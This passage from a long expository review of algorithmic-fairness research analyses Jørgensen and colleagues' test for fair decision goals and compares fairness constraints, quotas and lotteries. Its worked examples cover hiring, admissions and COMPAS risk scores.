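An employer who knows only the quality of applicants' work hires all of them and gains 175 per applicant on average. An employer who also knows who will take leave hires only the three quarters who won't, and gains 0.75 × 400 = 300 per applicant. Knowing about leave adds 125 per applicant, so the goal fails. Better data would make things worse, because it would help the employer avoid hiring future parents.

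Jørgensen and colleagues say this goal is arguably incompatible with EU law, which forbids less favourable treatment of workers who have applied for or taken parental leave. The passage they quote does not mention applicants who might take it later. They also point out that counterfactual fairness does not constrain the rule in this case. Leave comes after the application and has no effect on it, so any rule based on the application satisfies that definition, including one designed to predict who will take leave.

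Their remedy is to measure hours against what is normal for people with the same leave. The adjusted goal is

$$D\cdot Q\cdot\big(W-\mathbb{E}(W\mid S)\big),$$

where $D=1$ means hiring. This passes the test, but possibly for a bad reason. If hours depend only on leave and chance, the bracket averages zero for everybody, so the employer has no more reason to hire an excellent worker than a poor one. Adding the average hours of all applicants, $\mathbb{E}(W)$, inside the bracket solves the problem. Everyone is then credited with 1,450 hours on average, as in the last row of the table, and only quality counts. The cost of leave has not gone away: the employer still loses 500 on a worker of this quality who takes it, and has agreed to disregard that loss when hiring.

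### A goal with other people's bias in it

An institution can also build prejudice into its goal through how it measures success. In another example from the paper, a hospital scores its doctors after a year on their patients' recovery rate $M$ and their colleagues' ratings $N$. The colleagues favour one group ($S=1$) over the other ($S=-1$), and only the recovery rate is essential. A hospital that knew every applicant's recovery rate would still gain from learning each applicant's group, because the group predicts the ratings. Even the oracle policy would be unfair, because it would select people by a biased measure.

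In one of the paper's numerical versions, the score is $5N+6M$, and ratings average 3 points above zero in the favoured group and 3 below in the other. The obvious repair is to subtract $15S$, which removes what the bias added.

Many other goals would pass too. A hospital that valued every applicant equally would pass, and so would one that preferred doctors with low recovery rates. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge this, and look for the passing goal that stays closest to the original:

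$$\tilde U\in\arg\min_{U'\text{ passes}}\;\sup_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(U-U')^2\big],$$

where $\pi$ runs over the realisable policies. Among weighted sums of $S$, $N$ and $M$, the answer is $-15S+5N+7.48M$. Besides removing the bias, this goal puts more weight on recovery than before. A program given 10,000 simulated hiring records came up with almost the same weights, on average over a thousand runs.

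In this version the favoured group also has better recovery rates, averaging 8 points above zero against 8 below for the other group. The favoured group's average score was 63 under the original goal, 48 after the obvious repair and about 60 under the closest goal. The extra weight on the recovery rate therefore restores nearly four fifths of the advantage that the repair removed. The closest goal still passes because doctors with equal recovery rates have equal expected scores, whatever their group. But when the original goal is biased, staying close to it is a questionable aim, and the simpler repair looks better.

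The test also cannot detect prejudice itself. The paper assumes that the colleagues are biased, but if their ratings reflected real helpfulness that was more common in one group, the goal would fail in the same way unless helpfulness was on the list.

### Choosing students for a mathematics department

In a simulated admission to a mathematics department, 100,000 people apply and half get in. A third of the applicants belong to a disadvantaged minority. The department knows each applicant's group, test score and résumé score, and wants as many of its students as possible to graduate.

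Jørgensen and colleagues first try calling graduation itself (whether the applicant would graduate if admitted) essential. The goal then passes automatically. With all three inputs, the optimal policy sets a lower bar for the minority, which they don't think people would find unfair. But without the résumé score, the same goal leads to a higher bar for the minority.

The model's equations explain the reversal. Both scores depend on an unobserved factor that can be thought of as aptitude and is equally common in both groups. Minority applicants also tend to have lower test scores and much lower résumé scores. Graduation depends on aptitude and on both scores. A minority applicant probably has slightly more aptitude than a majority applicant with the same test score, but a much weaker résumé, and so a lower overall chance of graduating. To have the same chance, the minority applicant needs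 about 0.44 points more on the test, where the standard deviation is 1.4. Once the department can also see the résumé, equal scores on both measures point to greater aptitude in the minority applicant, whose two scores together can then be about 1.04 points lower for the same chance of graduating.

Because of the higher bar, Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that the test score is a more suitable essential feature than graduation. The original goal now fails, because among applicants with equal test scores, the department would gain from knowing their group. They repair the goal by subtracting 0.07 of a graduate for each majority student admitted. The department will then choose a minority applicant over a majority applicant whose chance of graduating is up to 7 percentage points higher.

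| | Original goal | Adjusted goal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 25,670 | 25,573 | −97 |
| Minority students admitted | 11,057 | 13,114 | +2,057 |
| Minority graduates | 5,067 | 5,461 | +394 |

Over a hundred repetitions, the department had on average 76 fewer graduates in total but 426 more from the minority. The loss is small because the students who gain or lose places are close to the cutoff. About 19 percent of the additional minority students graduate, compared with 24 percent of the majority students they replace.

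Economists and computer scientists had suggested diversity bonuses before, but had left their size to the decision maker's preferences. Jørgensen and colleagues see an advantage in letting their test determine the size. They are right that this is less arbitrary than picking a number if the essential features are settled, but in this example those features were not settled. The paper replaced graduation with the test score as the essential feature because of what the optimal policy looked like without résumés. By the test's own logic, the paper should have blamed the missing résumé score instead, because the goal passes when graduation is the essential feature.

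The bonus also addresses a problem that the department in the table doesn't have. The department has the résumé scores, so its original policy already set a lower bar for the minority. The bonus lowers that bar further to offset an incentive that would exist only if the department had to rely on test scores.

Adding the résumé score to the list would reverse the direction of the repair. The paper mentions that the original goal also fails when both scores are essential. It fails then because minority applicants are *more* likely to graduate than majority applicants with the same two scores, so the adjustment would have to give the majority a bonus.

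| Essential features | Verdict on the original goal | Who gets a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation | passes | nobody |
| Test score | fails | the minority |
| Test score and résumé score | fails | the majority |

All three lists seem defensible under the paper's rule of thumb, because a mathematics department could legitimately consider any of these facts, even if it were correlated with group membership.

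### Predicting who will reoffend

The experiment with real data uses records released by the news organisation ProPublica on defendants assessed with COMPAS, a commercial program that rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Jørgensen and colleagues trained their own program to predict the probability that a defendant would reoffend within two years. Its inputs were age, sex, race, number of prior offences, the COMPAS rating and whether the charge was a misdemeanour or a felony. They kept only Black and White defendants, the two largest groups.

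The program's goal was a low Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the person reoffends and 0 if not. For a prediction of 0.7, the squared difference is 0.09 if the person reoffends and 0.49 if not. Predicting the average risk for everyone gives a score of 0.250.

Only the degree of the charge counted as essential. Black defendants had higher recorded rates of reoffending than other defendants with the same degree of charge, so race still improved the predictions and the goal failed. The repair added a penalty of $\lambda$ times the predicted risk for each Black defendant, with $\lambda$ just large enough to make race useless to someone who knew the degree of the charge. Over 20 random splits of the data, $\lambda$ averaged 0.27.

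| | Original goal | Adjusted goal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean predicted risk, Black defendants | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Mean predicted risk, White defendants | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.215 |

The increase in the Brier score looks minor, but it gives up more than a fifth of the program's improvement on the 0.250 baseline. It also comes from a large change for each person affected. For a Black defendant whose actual chance of reoffending is $p$, the program now minimises

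$$p(1-D)^2+(1-p)D^2+\lambda D,$$

where $D$ is the prediction. The minimum is at $D=p-\lambda/2$, so the program subtracts about 13.5 percentage points from its best estimate, stopping at zero. The adjusted figure is no longer an estimate of risk. A judge who believed it and detained everyone at 50 percent or above would detain a White defendant with a risk of 55 percent and release a Black defendant with a risk of 63 percent.

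The size of the penalty depends on whatever difference remains between defendants with the same degree of charge. If the records overstate how often Black defendants reoffend, that could justify a lower figure, but the penalty is not based on an estimate of that error and would be just as large if the records were perfect. If prior offences were also essential, race would probably add less and the penalty would shrink, though a critic could object that prior offences reflect past policing. If reoffending itself were essential, as graduation was at first, the goal would pass and there would be no penalty.

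The adjustment makes more sense for a decision than for a forecast. A department can reasonably decide that it values something besides graduates, and it can use the table of results to see how many graduates it would give up. A court that wants to detain fewer Black defendants can likewise state that preference when it sets its cut-off. Building the preference into the risk estimate hides it from the judge who has to act on the estimate.

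### Who decides what is essential?

Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the essential features takes knowledge of the field and ethical judgment. Their main reply to critics is that rival approaches need the same kind of judgment. Causal definitions of fairness, for instance, require someone to decide which effects of sex or race on a decision are acceptable. The researchers also argue that anyone who rejects the optimal policy for the sake of fairness has in effect changed the goal, and that it is better to change it openly. Both points are fair, and a list of essential features is easier to criticise than a preference hidden in a program's settings.

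The test also has an advantage over causal definitions, because it needs only statistical relationships, while they require knowing what influences what. That knowledge can be unreliable. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) applied three methods for inferring causes to the same data on people's incomes, and found that a pathway relevant to fairness could appear with one method and be absent or unresolved with another.

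But the test shares a difficulty that Zanna and colleagues also identify. The same fact, such as education or neighbourhood, may be a legitimate reason for a difference in one account and a proxy for accumulated disadvantage in another. More data won't necessarily settle which account is right, because the disagreement is partly about values. They recommend keeping the competing accounts on record and giving a conclusion only as much authority as its support warrants. For the mathematics department, that would mean publishing all three verdicts, since an applicant would want to know that the bonus depends on whether résumés are on the list.

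Jørgensen and colleagues respond to unwelcome verdicts by reconsidering the list. In the hair-length example, dropping strength from the list leads to treating everyone alike. They also describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a fair policy. These concessions make the proposal more plausible, but less useful for telling whether the fault lies in the data or the goal. If a decision maker may revise the list whenever the optimal policy looks wrong, almost any unfair-looking policy can be blamed on the goal, even when the real problem is a missing résumé.

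EconPapers lists the paper in the 2026 volume of the *Journal of Causal Inference*, so other researchers have had little time to press such objections, and nobody seems to have published a response yet. One safeguard would be to choose the essential features before calculating any policy, as medical researchers choose a trial's outcomes in advance. This would change nothing in the parental-leave case, because quality of work is an obvious choice and the goal fails at once. In the admissions case, the department would have had to choose between graduation and test scores without knowing which group would benefit.

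## Do standard fairness constraints give a fairer policy?

Most research on fair algorithms keeps the decision maker's goal and restricts the policy. The decision maker picks the policy with the highest expected utility among the realisable policies that satisfy some definition of fairness. If the decision maker knows the true probabilities, such a constraint can never raise expected utility, because it only removes options, so it is justified only if it makes the policy fairer. The university with noisy grades is a good test because its goal is sound and its two groups are equally able, yet its optimal policy admits people with accurate grades almost twice as often as people with noisy ones.

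### Measuring a policy's mistakes

Jørgensen and colleagues propose to measure how far a policy falls short of the oracle policy, and they call the shortfall *undesert*. Let $V$ be what a person would be worth if admitted, and let $D$ be 1 if the policy admits them and 0 if it doesn't. The undesert in one person's case is

$$\delta=\max(V,0)-D\,V.$$

In the noisy-grade example, $V$ is ability minus 1. Rejecting an applicant with an ability of 2.5 therefore adds 1.5, admitting one with an ability of 0.6 adds 0.4, and correct decisions add nothing.

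Averaged over all applicants, the formula becomes

$$\mathbb{E}(\delta)=\mathbb{E}[\max(V,0)]-\mathbb{E}(U).$$

The first term is the oracle's expected utility, which doesn't depend on the policy, so the policy with the highest expected utility also has the lowest undesert. The oracle would give the university an expected utility of 0.0833 per applicant. The optimal policy gives 0.0251 with accurate grades and 0.0098 with noisy ones, so its undesert is 0.058 and 0.074, respectively.

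Both figures are as low as possible. A university that knows each applicant's group and has room for everyone it wants can minimise undesert in each group by choosing the best rule for each separately, as the clinician who knows each patient's race can. This isn't guaranteed if the university can't see group membership or has a fixed number of places, because helping one group may then mean more mistakes in the other.

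Members of the group with noisy grades still face larger mistakes on average. But no policy can reduce their undesert below 0.074 without better data, so the only way to equalise undesert is to increase it for the other group.

### Three constraints applied to noisy grades

| Policy | Admitted, accurate grades | Admitted, noisy grades | Undesert, accurate grades | Undesert, noisy grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
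| Optimal policy | 7.9% | 4.2% | 0.058 | 0.074 |
| Equalized odds | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| Demographic parity | 7.9% | 7.9% | 0.058 | 0.077 |
| Counterfactual fairness (admit nobody) | 0% | 0% | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The only pairs of grade bars that satisfy equalized odds here admit everybody or nobody. The chance of admission rises steeply with ability when grades are accurate and gently when they are noisy, so the two curves can cross but never coincide. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that the university can also satisfy the constraint by adding random noise to the accurate grades until they are as unreliable as the others, and then using a bar of 3 for everyone.

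This policy is the best the university can do under equalized odds. If equally able people have equal chances of admission, both groups bring the same expected utility per applicant, and the group with noisy grades can't bring more than 0.0098. For applicants with accurate grades who are worth admitting, the policy cuts the chance of admission from 33 to 16 percent, without any gain for applicants with noisy grades.

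Under demographic parity, the university keeps the bar of 2 for accurate grades and lowers the bar for noisy grades from 3 to 2.45. Of every 1,000 applicants with noisy grades, it now admits 37 more, of whom about 17 are worth admitting and 20 are not. These 37 have an average ability of 0.90, a little below the level that makes admission worthwhile. More noise makes this worse. If the noise variance were 8 instead of 2, the 7.9 percent of the group admitted would have an average ability of only 0.62.

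A rate of 7.9 percent for everyone is close to the best choice if few applicants have noisy grades, as in Jørgensen and colleagues' version, where they make up 1 percent of the total. If the groups are equally large, the best common rate is 6.0 percent, which gives undesert of 0.059 and 0.075 in the two groups. Both groups then do slightly worse than under the optimal policy.

Counterfactual fairness rules out any use of the grades here, for reasons explained in the section on causal constraints below, so the university can only admit everyone with the same probability. Since it would lose 1 on average for each applicant it admitted, the best such probability is zero. Jørgensen and colleagues grant that admitting no one might encourage the university to collect better data, but they don't consider it a serious answer to what the university should do with the data it has.

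All these totals weight losses from wrongful rejections and wrongful admissions equally. The next table separates the two losses for applicants with noisy grades. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Policy | Undesert from wrongful rejections | Undesert from wrongful admissions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 0.064 | 0.010 | 0.074 |
| Demographic parity | 0.054 | 0.024 | 0.077 |
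| Admit nobody | 0.083 | 0 | 0.083 |
| Admit everybody | 0 | 1.083 | 1.083 |

Someone who cares only about able people being rejected will prefer demographic parity to the optimal policy, but will prefer admitting everybody to either. A more moderate critic might just give wrongful rejections more weight than wrongful admissions. If the weight is more than about 1.4 times as large, demographic parity is better for this group than the optimal policy. But a university that accepted such weights would have a different goal, and the best policy for that goal would also lower the admission threshold for the group with accurate grades.

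### Levelling down

*Levelling down* means reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off while helping nobody. Adding noise to accurate grades is a pure case. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) connects the problem to an old argument against egalitarianism that the philosopher Derek Parfit made well known. If equality were valuable in itself, the argument goes, there would be something good about blinding the sighted. An egalitarian can answer that other values outweigh equality in such a case. A program that maximises utility under a strict fairness constraint doesn't allow for this, because it must satisfy the constraint however much utility is lost.

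This also happens in practice. Under a settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta changed how it delivers certain ads, such as those for housing, so that the people who see them better match the eligible audience by sex and estimated race. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the system with real ads. The system reduced the disparities that the settlement measures, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement's measures did not require the total number of views to stay the same.

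As one remedy, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* suggests requiring equality only to the extent that it leaves no group worse off than it would have been without the requirement. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) applies a similar condition to image and language models, requiring that a fairer model have no higher error risk for any group than the baseline model.

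How much such a floor allows depends on the starting policy. If the noisy-grade university starts from its optimal policy, a rule against increasing any group's undesert leaves it no alternative, because undesert is already at its minimum in both groups. If it starts from a worse policy, such as a single bar for everyone, it can reduce undesert in both groups.

### The price of equal rates in bail decisions

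Estimates of the losses that fairness constraints cause in practice often go back to Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. They selected 3,377 Black and White defendants from ProPublica's data on people assessed with COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. Using these defendants' data, but not their race, they trained a model to predict whether someone would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. Each rule they compared had to detain 30 percent of defendants and prevent as much violent crime as possible.

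Without a fairness constraint, the best rule is a single cut-off on risk. It detains 39 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of White defendants. Among people who were not arrested for a violent crime in the following two years, it detains 31 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of White defendants. Three constraints reduce such gaps, but each has a drawback.

| Detention rates must be equal among | Detainees whom the single cut-off would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
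|---|---|---|
| All defendants (demographic parity) | 17% | 9% |
| Defendants who would not commit a violent crime | 14% | 7% |
| Defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the best rule under each fairness constraint uses different cut-offs by race. Because the number of jail places is fixed, the court then has to release one higher-risk defendant for every lower-risk defendant it newly detains. The researchers see a conflict between two ideas of equality, since a single cut-off holds everyone to the same standard of risk.

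They also show that the single cut-off would usually produce unequal rates even if both groups had the same average risk. If risk is more spread out in one group, more of its members lie above a high cut-off. This happens at the noisy-grade university, where estimates of ability are more spread out when grades are accurate. Unequal rates alone therefore don't show that a decision maker held one group to a stricter standard.

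The estimated harms depend on what the study counts. It measures arrests rather than crimes, although Corbett-Davies and Goel note that researchers believe arrests for violent offences are less distorted by policing than arrests for minor ones. It also counts only "immediate" utility, which leaves out the long-term effects of jailing one community at twice the rate of another. A 9 percent rise in violent crime is serious, but the study does not estimate the value of what the community gets in return.

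### Why causal constraints can displease everyone

A harsher result concerns definitions of fairness that refer to cause and effect. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, consider a college that sees applicants' race and test scores and has a limited number of places. The people with a say in admissions all want graduates, and they may also want more students from an underrepresented group, though they disagree about how much this matters. The value of admitting someone with characteristics $x$ is

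$$u(x)=P(\text{graduates if admitted}\mid x)+\lambda\cdot\mathbf{1}(\text{belongs to the target group}),$$

where each person has their own $\lambda$, which is zero or more.

A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if every one of these people would prefer some other feasible policy. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, Nilforoshan and colleagues computed the best policy under each of several causal definitions of fairness. For each of these policies, another policy admitted more students from the target group and produced more graduates.

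They prove in their main theorem that this is the normal case. The theorem covers counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness (a variant that lets the protected attribute influence a decision along only some causal routes), and two definitions that compare people who would have the same outcomes. One of these two, counterfactual equalized odds, requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and likewise among those who would not. The argument for that definition is as follows.

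1. A policy that is not dominated must use a bar for each group, since everyone agrees on how to rank applicants within a group.
2. Equal rates among future graduates tie one group's bar to the other's, and the number of places then fixes both.
3. The rates must also be equal among applicants who would not graduate. With both bars already fixed, only a coincidence could make this true.

The theorem gives "coincidence" a precise meaning. If one drew the population's characteristics at random from any smooth distribution over the possibilities, the probability of an exception would be zero.

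Counterfactual fairness often has a more extreme result. Here, it forces the college to admit everyone with the same probability. If the applicant with the highest chance of admission had belonged to the other group, their test score might have been any of the possible scores. The constraint therefore requires the average chance of admission over those scores to equal the applicant's own. An average can equal the maximum only if every chance in it is equally high, so everyone in the other group must have that same chance. Repeating the argument in the opposite direction shows the same for the first group. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and age had no causal connection with race, it could select by age, but still not by test score.

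There are exceptions. If changing someone's race would shift their score by a fixed amount, the college can satisfy counterfactual fairness with two bars that differ by that amount. This is true of the biased grades discussed earlier. A favoured applicant with a grade of 1.5 passes the favoured group's bar, and would also have passed the penalised group's bar with the −0.5 they would have had there, so the policy that makes no mistakes is also counterfactually fair. Jørgensen and colleagues show that this agreement is fragile, because counterfactual fairness permits only a lottery once each group's grades also contain their own individual noise.

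The theorem does not apply to a milder causal definition, which requires that the same proportion of rejected applicants in each group would have graduated if admitted. Some undominated policies can meet this requirement, but Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that none does in a common type of case where the target group has a lower average graduation rate.

The theorem's stakeholders differ only in how much they value diversity. They don't include someone who thinks equally able people should have equal chances even if that means fewer graduates and less diversity. That person could accept a dominated policy without contradiction. But people usually favor such constraints because they expect them to help a disadvantaged group, and those people have reason to object if the group ends up with fewer places.

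Later work has used the result to argue for changing the goal. Jørgensen and colleagues prefer a bonus for the disadvantaged group, partly because a policy that maximises the number of graduates plus this bonus cannot be dominated in this way. They also extend the objection to path-specific fairness. In a version of their hospital example, interviewers' ratings are equally good on average for both groups and have no systematic bias. They do contain individual noise, which would have been different had the applicant belonged to the other group. If the hospital treats the path through the ratings as unfair, the theorem suggests that it must ignore the ratings. The floors against levelling down address a similar worry but keep the constraints.

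### When a quota improves the selection

The comparisons so far favour the optimal policy because the decision maker knows how noisy each group's grades are and adjusts for it. Many institutions don't know this or may not use it. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* compares quotas with a selector who takes the highest scores. With a fixed number of places and equally able groups, requiring equal selection rates always raises the average quality of those selected. A weaker quota never lowers it. An example is the American "four-fifths rule", under which one group's selection rate must be at least 80 percent of the other's.

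The noisy-grade example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the groups are equally large and the university has places for 6 percent of all applicants.

| Rule | Admitted, accurate grades | Admitted, noisy grades | Average ability of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest grades | 4.2% | 7.9% | 1.23 |
| Equal rates | 6.0% | 6.0% | 1.27 |
| Optimal policy | 7.9% | 4.2% | 1.29 |

Equal selection rates recover about three quarters of what the university loses by ignoring the noise, but they take places away from the group with noisy grades, which the simple rule favours when places are scarce. If that group is disadvantaged, the result supports quotas as a way to select better students, but they harm the people they are usually meant to help. The gain is less certain when selection has two stages, because a quota on the shortlist can slightly reduce the quality of the final choice, depending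 on how long the shortlist is.

Quotas do help a disadvantaged group if the scores systematically underrate its members. The same paper describes a model by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which an employer unknowingly divides one group's true quality by a number greater than 1. If the bias is large enough, the "Rooney rule", which requires interviewing at least one candidate from the underrepresented group, improves the quality of those interviewed.

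In the earlier example of biased grades, a university makes no mistakes if a quota forces it to take the top half of each group. It needs to know each applicant's group, but not how large the bias is or even that there is one. This works only because the two groups are equally able. If they weren't, the same quota would introduce errors.

### Protection against a wrong model or a wrong goal

A constraint can similarly limit the damage from a decision maker's false beliefs. Suppose the noisy-grade university thinks the noise variance for the second group is 4, when it is really 2. It then sets a bar of 5 instead of 3 and admits only 0.2 percent of the group, with undesert of 0.082. Demographic parity now does better, at 0.077, because it doesn't depend on this estimate.

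Comparing error rates can also reveal discrimination that a single cut-off hides. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a court that detains everyone with a risk above 30 percent. In both groups, Black and White, a fifth of defendants would reoffend. The court uses Black defendants' prior arrests to sort them into risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent, but it ignores White defendants' records and gives them all the average of 20 percent. Each risk estimate matches the reoffending rate of the people who receive it, and the cut-off is the same for all, yet the court detains only Black defendants. Comparing detention rates among people who would not reoffend would reveal the disparity, but not whether the court had ignored better information about White defendants or never had any.

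*Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2019) argues for causal constraints mainly because past injustice affects the data. Its example is a hotline for reports of child abuse, where staff decide which families a caseworker should visit. If race influenced earlier decisions to investigate families or take children away, a program trained on the records will treat the consequences of those decisions as facts about risk. The paper proposes finding the probability distribution closest to the observed one among those in which race has no effect through the causal pathways that experts and the public consider unacceptable. The program then learns its policy from this adjusted distribution.

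This matters for the theorem about dominated policies, which uses predicted graduation rates without adjustment. If unfair treatment at the college lowers some students' chances of graduating, a policy predicted to produce fewer graduates isn't clearly worse. But like other causal definitions, the proposal by Nabi and colleagues depends on uncertain knowledge of what influences what.

A constraint is a much less reliable remedy when the goal itself is prejudiced. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a college that can observe ability perfectly but wants to admit only members of one group. The groups have the same average ability, but the unwanted group's abilities are more spread out. Under equalized odds, the college's best policy is to use ability as a proxy for group membership. It admits everyone with an ability between −1.18 and 1.18, because people near the average are more likely to belong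 to the favoured group. This policy satisfies equalized odds exactly, yet it admits 76 percent of the favoured group and 59 percent of the other, and turns away the most able applicants from both.

Constraints may do more good by changing what institutions measure. Suppose, as in Jørgensen and colleagues' version, that 1 percent of applicants have noisy grades, and that better exams could make these as accurate as the rest. Under the optimal policy, the university would gain 0.0154 per applicant in that small group, or about 0.00015 averaged over all applicants, so it may well decide against new exams. Under equalized odds, the small group's noisy grades limit how well the university can select from all applicants, so the same improvement would gain it 0.0154 for every applicant, a hundred times as much in total.

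This is probably the best argument for a constraint that looks pointless in the table of policies. It holds only if the university can improve the exams and expects the constraint to last. Until the new exams arrive, able applicants with accurate grades lose places because of the constraint.

### When the population is only an estimate

So far the decision maker has needed to know the population to check whether a policy satisfies a constraint. If the decision maker has only an estimate of the population, a policy that looks fair in the estimate may be unfair in the actual population.

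In *Bayesian Fairness*, Dimitrakakis, Liu and colleagues (2019) study a decision maker who has several possible models of the population and a probability for each. Their fairness condition, which they call balance, is a form of equalized odds. They prove that even when every model allows a useful policy that is balanced under that model, the only policy balanced under all of them may be one that ignores the data about individuals.

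In a variant of the biased-grades example, the university knows that grades give one group a point too many and the other a point too few, but thinks either group is equally likely to be the favoured one. It could guess which group is favoured and set a bar of 1 for that group and −1 for the other. These bars are perfectly fair if the guess is right, but if it is wrong, they admit 2 percent of one group and 98 percent of the other. The only pairs of bars that are fair in both cases admit everyone or no one.

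It might seem natural to average the two models and look for a policy that is fair on average. In the averaged model the grades are unbiased, so a single bar at 0 appears to give equally able people equal chances. Yet in both of the possible worlds it admits 84 percent of one group and 16 percent of the other. Dimitrakakis and colleagues therefore measure the unfairness under each model first and average afterwards, so that opposite errors can't cancel out. The decision maker then maximises

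$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}(\text{utility})-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}(\text{unfairness}),$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on fairness and both averages run over the possible models. This gives up exact fairness in return for avoiding policies that would be very unfair under a plausible model. In general, the less the decision maker knows, the more random the resulting policy. As the evidence accumulates and the probabilities concentrate near the true model, a policy that is fair by either way of averaging becomes nearly fair in fact.

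Zhu and Ryzhov (2022), in *Optimal data-driven hiring with equity for underrepresented groups*, reach a similar conclusion about demographic parity. In their model, an employer predicts applicants' performance from their qualifications and hires one of them. As in Cornell and Welch's model of competition for jobs, hiring the applicant with the best prediction can shut out a group almost completely when the pool is large, even if the group's predicted performance is just as good on average and only slightly less spread out. Zhu and Ryzhov therefore consider demographic parity the right standard for competitive hiring. An employer who wants the best performance among all the fair policies has no reason to pick members of the protected group at random, even though, as critics often complain, doing so can satisfy demographic parity.

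Their ideal policy compares the best candidate from each group. If 3 of 10 applicants belong to the minority, the best minority candidate should get the job in 30 percent of such cases, those where they compare most favorably with the best majority candidate. The employer has to know how the gap between the two candidates is distributed to correctly set the margin at which the minority candidate is hired.

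An employer with a finite amount of past data cannot know this exactly. Zhu and Ryzhov prove that the only policies guaranteed to be perfectly fair for every population are those that ignore qualifications, such as always hiring the first person on the list. The data determine which combinations of qualifications are selected, but many different populations could have produced the same data. A rule that balances the groups in one of these populations will fail to do so in another.

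An employer can still approximate the ideal policy by estimating the margin from past applicants. Zhu and Ryzhov show that the probability of choosing someone other than the ideal policy's candidate is then at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of past cases. Halving this bound takes four times as much data, and no method can guarantee a faster rate. In tests on simulated applicants and on records of more than 20,000 law students, their policy reduced disparities far more than the alternatives they tried, often with a negligible loss of performance.

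## Is it better to draw lots or to gather more data?

Sometimes a university can't learn anything useful about the members of one group from its data. This happens in Jørgensen and colleagues' variant of the biased grades, where one group's weak members get accurate grades and its able members get grades equal to the negative of their ability. At each grade, half of this group's members are above average and half are equally far below it, so admitting any of them has an expected utility of 0.

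| Treatment of this group | Able members admitted | Weak members admitted | Expected utility per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Admit everyone | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Toss a coin for each person | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Admit people born on odd days | about 50% | about 50% | 0 |

Undesert, the expected shortfall from the oracle policy, is 0.40 per member in every row. The university admits every able member of the other group, whose grades are accurate.

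Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that every optimal policy passes their test here, including those that reject the whole group, and they find it unclear which policy is fairest. But read strictly, their definition allows fewer policies, because a policy may use an input only if that input adds value to the others. A university that sees only grades can already reach the highest possible expected utility by admitting everyone with a grade above 0, so learning the applicants' groups adds nothing. Nobody in the mismeasured group has a grade above 0, so the only policy the definition allows rejects all of them, although the condition was meant to prevent arbitrary discrimination.

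The options in such a tie have the same expected utility, so the university is free to choose between them on grounds of fairness. A coin toss gives every member of the group the same chance without lowering expected utility. But a small change in the utilities can break an exact tie. If each admission also reduced the university's utility by 0.01, rejecting the whole group would become the only optimal policy, and a coin toss would slightly lower expected utility.

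### A chance that matches the evidence

Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, defend lotteries even when the evidence favours one person. If the evidence gives a probability of $\rho$ that A deserves a place at least as much as B, their axiom requires that A have at least a $\rho$ chance of doing at least as well as B. For example, they consider it highly unfair to always rank a job applicant with a 3.9 grade average above one with a 3.8, because the gap is weak evidence that the first applicant is better.

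Suppose each average measures the applicant's true level with an error that has a standard deviation of 0.2. The first applicant then has a 64 percent chance of being better. Under the axiom, the first should get the job 64 percent of the time and the second 36 percent. The employer loses 0.036 grade points in expected quality, because it forgoes the expected lead of 0.1 in 36 percent of cases.

The lottery also makes it less likely that the better applicant gets the job. Always choosing the first applicant is right 64 percent of the time, while the lottery picks the better applicant with a probability of 0.64² + 0.36², or 54 percent. But the lottery gives the second applicant a chance, which they never have under the optimal policy, even if they are the better one.

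For rankings, Singh and colleagues require that each person be among the top $k$ with at least the probability that they belong there:

$$P(x\text{ ranked in top }k)\;\ge\;\phi\cdot P(x\text{ belongs in top }k).$$

The requirement is the full axiom at $\phi=1$ and disappears at $\phi=0$. At $\phi=0.5$, the second applicant needs only an 18 percent chance. A simple way to satisfy the full axiom is to draw a possible merit level for each person from the distribution the evidence supports, then rank people by the draws.

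The measured loss in ranking quality is small. Singh and colleagues ranked films by their estimated average rating, 40 at a time, using a tenth of the ratings in a public data set. Full fairness reduced a standard measure of ranking quality by less than one percentage point, and by at most 2 percent under the most extreme settings. They note that the industry would consider a 2 percent loss substantial.

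They also recommended papers to people attending a computer science conference in 2020. Of those who used the system, 213 got the ordinary ranking and 248 got the randomised one. Randomising roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure. Both groups looked at about 10.8 pages of recommendations, but users with the randomised ranking read 28 percent fewer abstracts and saved more bookmarks. None of these differences in use was statistically significant, and with so few users the experiment could have missed a real harm to users.

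A slightly worse film recommendation does little harm, but a mistake in admissions can do much more. The university with noisy grades could apply the principle by admitting each applicant with a probability equal to the chance that their ability is above 1, the level that makes admission worthwhile.

| | Optimal policy | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted, accurate grades | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| Admitted, noisy grades | 4.2% | 15.9% |
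| Able applicants admitted, accurate grades | 33% | 39% |
| Able applicants admitted, noisy grades | 16% | 30% |
| Expected utility per applicant, accurate grades | 0.025 | −0.038 |
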